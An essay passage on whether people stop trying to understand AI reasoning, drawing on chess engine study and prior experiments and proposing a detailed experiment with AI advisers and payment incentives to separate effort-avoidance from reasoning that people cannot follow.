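Chess players have had superhuman programs, called engines, for longer than Go players have. A player preparing for a tournament enters a position and sees the engine's preferred moves with a score, where +0.5 means an advantage of about half a pawn. If she doesn't see why her own idea is worse, she tries it on the screen and sees what the engine plays in reply. She can keep trying moves this way until she understands the reason or gives up.

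The reason for a chess engine's move sometimes becomes clear within three moves, but sometimes the advantage emerges only after 20 quiet moves that seem to have no common purpose. In that case, the player can memorise the engine's moves or choose a move with a slightly lower score and a plan she understands. The second option is often sensible, because her opponent will eventually do something she has not prepared for, and she will have to continue without the engine.

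Asimov Press says that this kind of study has made today's top grandmasters stronger than those of any earlier generation, although they often can't fully explain the engines' play. They can benefit from studying some of the moves without understanding all of them.

*The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026), an essay written in the spirit of the Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics, draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same practice. Jeannot notes that people trust an engine's move because the engine wins, and fears that scientists will come to accept theories in the same way. Jeannot also shares Park's fear that institutions will train fewer scientists. The essay offers no data on whether either is happening.

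Chess and Go tournaments ban engines during play, so a player who understands an idea wins more games than one who has to look it up. Codeforces users who compete in elite contests are in the same position. Most work has no such restriction, and a programmer who never has to work without her AI assistant gains much less from understanding what it does. This difference probably matters more than the difficulty of the reasoning.

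### Tasks that people could have understood

The fear behind the argument is that people will stop trying to understand AI reasoning because it is beyond them. Most of the experiments can't test this, because the participants could have understood the task. Anyone can check the price of a bat and a ball with simple addition. Trio has a manual, and in half an hour the programmers without AI learned much of what the quiz covered. The reviewers at the company He and colleagues studied could presumably have followed most of the code with enough time.

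These experiments therefore show that people make less effort when help is available. This problem is older than AI, since people stopped doing long division when they got calculators, though most could have carried on. If people stop trying to understand AI because help is available, paying them for the mistakes they find should bring back much of the effort, as it did in Shaw and Nave's experiment. People who stop because they can't follow the reasoning will need better explanations, and paying them more will do little.

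Evidence from Go and chess comes closer to covering reasoning that is beyond people's understanding, but nobody randomly assigned players to systems they could or could not follow. The games' rules also make understanding unusually valuable. No experiment has independently varied whether an explanation exists, how much effort it takes to follow, and whether following it benefits the person.

### An experiment that would separate the two causes

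An experiment could ask participants to predict which of 40 imaginary machines will break down, with help from an AI adviser that is wrong about four of them. For half of the participants, the adviser would use a rule that people can learn, such as one based on temperature, speed and load. The rule would ignore the machine's age, and all its mistakes would involve old machines. Someone who followed an explanation of the rule could therefore work out when to distrust the adviser.

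For the other half, the adviser would add up 200 readings, each with a weight of +1 or −1 that the experimenters had chosen at random. Its mistakes would follow no simple pattern. These participants would receive a text of the same length that truthfully described part of the calculation but did not help them find the mistakes. Because the weights were random, the experimenters could be almost certain that no short explanation existed.

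Within each half, some participants would get an explanation that takes about two minutes to work through, and others would get one that takes about 15. They could skip it and earn 10p a minute on an easy task, so reading it would cost them either 20p or £1.50. Each wrong prediction would cost some participants £2 and others 5p. A person who understood the rule might catch three of the adviser's four mistakes. At £2 each, this would save her £6, so even the long explanation would be worth reading, but at 5p each it would save her only 15p, which is less than the 20p cost of reading the short one.

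This gives eight groups. A ninth would work without an adviser, to show how much effort people make on their own. Everyone with an adviser would have to study its text for a few practice machines, because people who never open an explanation can't find out whether they can follow it.

The experimenters would record how long people spent on the text and how many of the adviser's mistakes they caught. They would also change one reading on a machine and ask people to predict the result without the adviser. If people only weigh the effort of reading against the money at stake, they should read the text when the explanation exists and each mistake costs £2, and skip it when each mistake costs 5p. If they skip it even when reading would clearly pay, they are giving up too easily. If simply having an adviser makes people stop thinking, those who skip the text should also learn less from the examples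 than people who have no adviser.

A second stage would test whether reasoning that people can't follow makes them stop trying to understand. Everyone would get a new adviser with a short, clear explanation, and every mistake would cost £2. If the people who had started with the unexplained adviser read this explanation as often as the others, their earlier experience did no lasting harm. If they read it less often, they had learned to expect trying to be pointless. Horvitz and West warned about this loss of interest, which the existing experiments can't detect.

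Suppose 60% of people in one half and 50% in the other opened the new explanation. The experiment would need about 390 people in each half, or roughly 100 in each of the eight groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% threshold. Shaw and Nave recruited more people than that for their experiments.

An afternoon experiment with imaginary machines would not show what happens over a career. A software company could run a longer experiment by giving explanations of AI-written code to a randomly chosen group of the programmers who review it. After six months, the company would give all the programmers explanations, plant harmless faults in the code and pay for each one found. It could then measure whether those who had worked without explanations still bothered to read them.
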